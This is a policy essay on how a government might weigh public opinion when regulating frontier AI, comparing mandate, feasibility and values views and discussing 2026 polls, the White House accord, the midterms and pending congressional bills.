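Suppose surveys on frontier AI convince a government that most of its citizens would choose mandatory standards over a ban. The government could treat that preference as an instruction to adopt standards, as a sign of which laws could pass and last, or as evidence of what people value, leaving experts to judge which law would best serve those values.

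### Instructions, limits or evidence

On the mandate view, the government should do what most citizens want. Frontier AI exposes everyone to its dangers, and a restriction could cost anyone a job or a medical treatment, so nobody's preference should count for more than anyone else's. People are also more likely to follow rules they agree with, as Lundgren and Tallberg argue. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but that it was unclear what lawmakers would do with it. Someone who holds the mandate view could use polls to decide which policy to choose, and would have the most reason to choose standards, because they beat both a ban and no regulation in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. The classic objection comes from the British politician Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol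 in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion.

The feasibility view holds, more modestly, that public opinion can't show which law is right but does limit which laws a government can pass and enforce. Sargent and colleagues argue that even well-designed oversight may meet resistance or open hostility without public support, and that governments have more room to act through institutions that people consider legitimate. On this view, support matters when it is so low that the law would fail or the next government would repeal it. The difference between 65% and 80% support hardly matters, since either is enough.

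On the values view, citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defended this kind of division in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). A citizen can say how much danger she would accept for faster medical progress without knowing how to inspect a data centre, just as a patient can tell a surgeon which side effects she would accept without knowing how to operate.

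### Four objections

If many survey answers are non-attitudes, the mandate view is weakened most, because a government can't follow an instruction that nobody really gave. In the RAND survey, 48% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 10 out of 10, but the most common answer about who should run such systems was "none of the above". People seem surer that somebody should monitor AI than about who should be in charge of it, so non-attitudes are probably more common on the second question. This favours the values view.

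A defender of the mandate view can reply that governments should follow only those preferences that survive a briefing, as support for testing did in the Maryland surveys. On the feasibility view, shallow support is a problem because it may disappear once opponents start to advertise. Leading the Future, a political network partly funded by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Legislators need to know what people will think after such a campaign, which a poll taken beforehand can't show.

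Whoever writes a survey decides which options people can choose from. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that control over the options can often determine the result, so a vote may not reveal any will of the people. In the June poll, the same ban beat no regulation but lost to standards, so its result depended on the alternative offered. One remedy is to let rival groups, such as an AI company, a trade union and a campaign for a ban, each add an option. Nobody could then defeat the Condorcet winner by changing the order of the pairings, although an option that was still missing might have beaten it.

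The values view is less exposed to this problem, because a question about acceptable danger doesn't need a list of laws. The question does need clear wording, though. On 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If that usage spreads, some respondents may think a question about banning superintelligence is about AI in general.

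A majority may also care only mildly about a policy that a minority strongly opposes, a problem Robert Dahl examined in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). If 60 people would each gain one unit of well-being from a cap and 40 would each lose three, a majority vote would pass the cap even though the total losses would be twice the total gains. A supporter of the mandate view can answer that votes should ignore intensity because people could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating. Open meetings have this weakness. In the British government's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, the people who chose to attend were more hostile to the crops than the general public.

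The feasibility view has the opposite weakness. It accounts for the intensity of people's preferences, but it also treats the influence of money as a fact about what can pass. Minorities on both sides feel strongly about AI. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good, according to The Pulse of NH. The AI companies have much more at stake than most of the public and far more money to spend.

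None of the three views easily accounts for people who were never asked. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that everyone a decision might affect has a claim to a say in it. For frontier AI, that would include almost everyone alive and many people not yet born. An American majority can accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but it is much less clear that it can accept the same risk on behalf of Kenyans. Supporters of the mandate view can reply that governments often make decisions that affect foreigners and can negotiate treaties when the effects are serious. The problem is worst for the feasibility view, because a law may be easy to pass precisely when the people it harms can't vote. Supporters of the values view can partly address the problem by asking citizens how much weight to give foreigners and later generations,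 although those people might want more weight than citizens would give them.

The values view holds up best against these objections, but it works only if governments can separate questions about values from questions about facts. An expert who calls a risk "acceptable" is answering both kinds of question, judging how large the risk is and how much risk people should tolerate.

### Which questions citizens can answer

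| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| How much danger is acceptable in return for faster progress? | Citizens |
| Who should pay for a restriction? | Citizens |
| Whom do people trust to enforce it? | Citizens |
| Can inspectors verify that developers stay below a compute threshold? | Technical experts |
| Would fewer new data centres slow frontier AI? | Technical experts |
| How high should the threshold be? | Both |
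| When should a pause end? | Both |
| Should federal rules replace stricter state rules? | Both |

Public trust in an inspector doesn't show that the inspector is competent, and people can oppose a data centre without knowing how blocking it would affect AI development. Praveen Agrawal, an executive at OakNorth, told NDTV (2026) that enough capacity was already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. If he is right, a voter who opposed a new data centre to slow frontier AI would wait years for any effect.

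Setting a compute threshold involves both technical questions and value judgments. For example, experts might expect a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to leave a 1% chance of disaster over ten years, and a limit of 10²⁵ to reduce that chance to 0.3% but delay some medical advances by two years. Better research could improve those estimates, but it couldn't show whether the lower risk was worth the delay. Verification also involves a value judgment. If inspectors would catch four out of five secret training runs, someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

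Experts can estimate what it costs a company to comply with 50 different state laws, but they can't settle how much a state's voters should be able to decide for themselves. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and the states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard and warned that conflicting rules would burden small businesses most.

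The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, shows why popular aims need technical scrutiny. Voters in the June poll overwhelmingly wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down certain systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But it would apply only to systems that companies offer to others, and would exclude incidents during structured testing. The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered it. Voters can reasonably demand an off switch, but few would notice that gap.

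### Scoring four instruments

A government can combine these judgements by scoring each instrument on several criteria and weighting each criterion. The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 10. Fairness here means distributive fairness, which for a cap would depend on how the government divided the limit among developers.

| | Public support | Risk reduction | Feasibility | Fairness |
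|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Compute cap | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Pause | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Research funding | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

If risk reduction has a weight of *w* and the other three criteria share the remaining weight equally, an instrument's total is

*w* × risk reduction + ((1 − *w*)/3) × (support + feasibility + fairness).

| Weight on risk reduction | Standards | Cap | Pause | Research funding |
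|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.50 | 5.50 | 5.00 | **6.75** |
| 40% | **6.20** | 6.00 | 5.40 | 6.00 |
| 70% | 5.60 | **7.00** | 6.20 | 4.50 |

Research funding scores highest if risk reduction has less than a third of the weight, standards if it has between a third and about 44%, and the cap if it has more. The pause can't score highest with any weights, even if the other three criteria are weighted unequally, so its supporters would have to dispute the scores. If they persuaded the government to give it 9 for risk reduction, it would score 7.60 with the 70% weight and beat the cap.

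The weights are a value judgement because they set how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another. With 40% on risk reduction and 20% on fairness, a point of risk reduction is worth two points of fairness. Experts could test inspection methods and revise the cap's score for risk reduction, but no test could show that the right ratio was two rather than four. Two people could accept every score in the table and still prefer different instruments, because one cares more about preventing a catastrophe and the other about sharing the costs fairly.

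Anyone choosing weights also needs to know what the scores mean. A 40% weight on risk reduction is hard to interpret without knowing whether a score of 10 means halving the risk or eliminating it.

Someone with a strict mandate view would put all the weight on public support and choose standards. On the feasibility view, the government would instead set a minimum feasibility score. If that minimum were 5, only standards and research funding would remain, and standards would rank first even with 70% of the weight on risk reduction. On the values view, citizens would choose the weights and experts would score risk reduction. In any of these cases, a government that counts public support both as a criterion and as part of feasibility gives it more weight than the table shows.

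### The White House accord and public opinion

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

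The administration has since added dates. The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Between 9 and 13 October, soon after the accord was signed, two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. Majorities of Democrats (80%), independents (66%) and Republicans (54%) wanted more regulation. The Czech news report *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* (iDNES.cz) gives 67% as the share who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which is a separate question. The share wanting more regulation was about the same as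 in the Annenberg surveys earlier in the year, so the accord doesn't seem to have satisfied many people, though some respondents may not have heard of it.

Voters in the June poll had also clearly preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review, so the administration chose the less popular approach. That choice is hard to defend on the mandate view. The administration could instead argue, in line with the values view, that voters want both safety and an American lead, and that self-policing is a better way to get them than a law. That claim about effectiveness needs evidence. Meeting the deadlines would show that the companies had hired auditors and written standards, but not that the auditors could find a dangerous model or stop its release.

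### Whether AI moved votes in November

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Yet Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Both results can be true, because NBC's respondents could call several issues crucial, while Cygnal's seem to have had to choose one.

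If AI led 1% of voters to switch from the Republican to the Democrat, Democrats would gain two points on their opponents, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. That could win some close seats, but it probably couldn't explain a lead of 86 seats in the House.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, and they still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

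Newsweek rated members of Congress on their AI records, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were AI "boosters". That means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would contain 12 on average.

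Individual races are no clearer. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, connects a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district to data centres, but one result can't show how much they mattered relative to everything else voters cared about. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised before the election to stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he still lost. Researchers could learn more by testing whether places where companies had proposed data centres swung further towards Democrats after 2024 than similar places without proposals.

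Local ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters wanted. Opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them, so a tendency to say yes can't explain the result. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

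These votes still provide only a narrow mandate. Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, and some measures were only advisory. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) accepts that communities may reject data centres but criticises Sanders for citing the local results to support a national ban. The criticism is fair, because a town that votes against a data centre hasn't voted to stop other towns from building one.

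The election was not a clear endorsement of the Democrats' AI plans either. In the October poll, 26% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither.

### What Congress has done since

In its first move, on 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some data centre costs and change how the federal government issues permits, Crowell & Moring report. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Polls suggest both kinds of measure are popular, but neither would restrict what American companies may train.

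Mandatory standards have made less progress. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would also let states keep stricter rules, whereas the original would have stopped them from adding new duties in several areas. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and at the start of December the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

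Large majorities in both parties supported standards in June, but popularity does not make a policy feasible. Trump opposes heavy regulation and can veto a popular bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the new Democratic majorities would need support from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Representative Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author on the FRONTIER Act, has not yet agreed to her changes.
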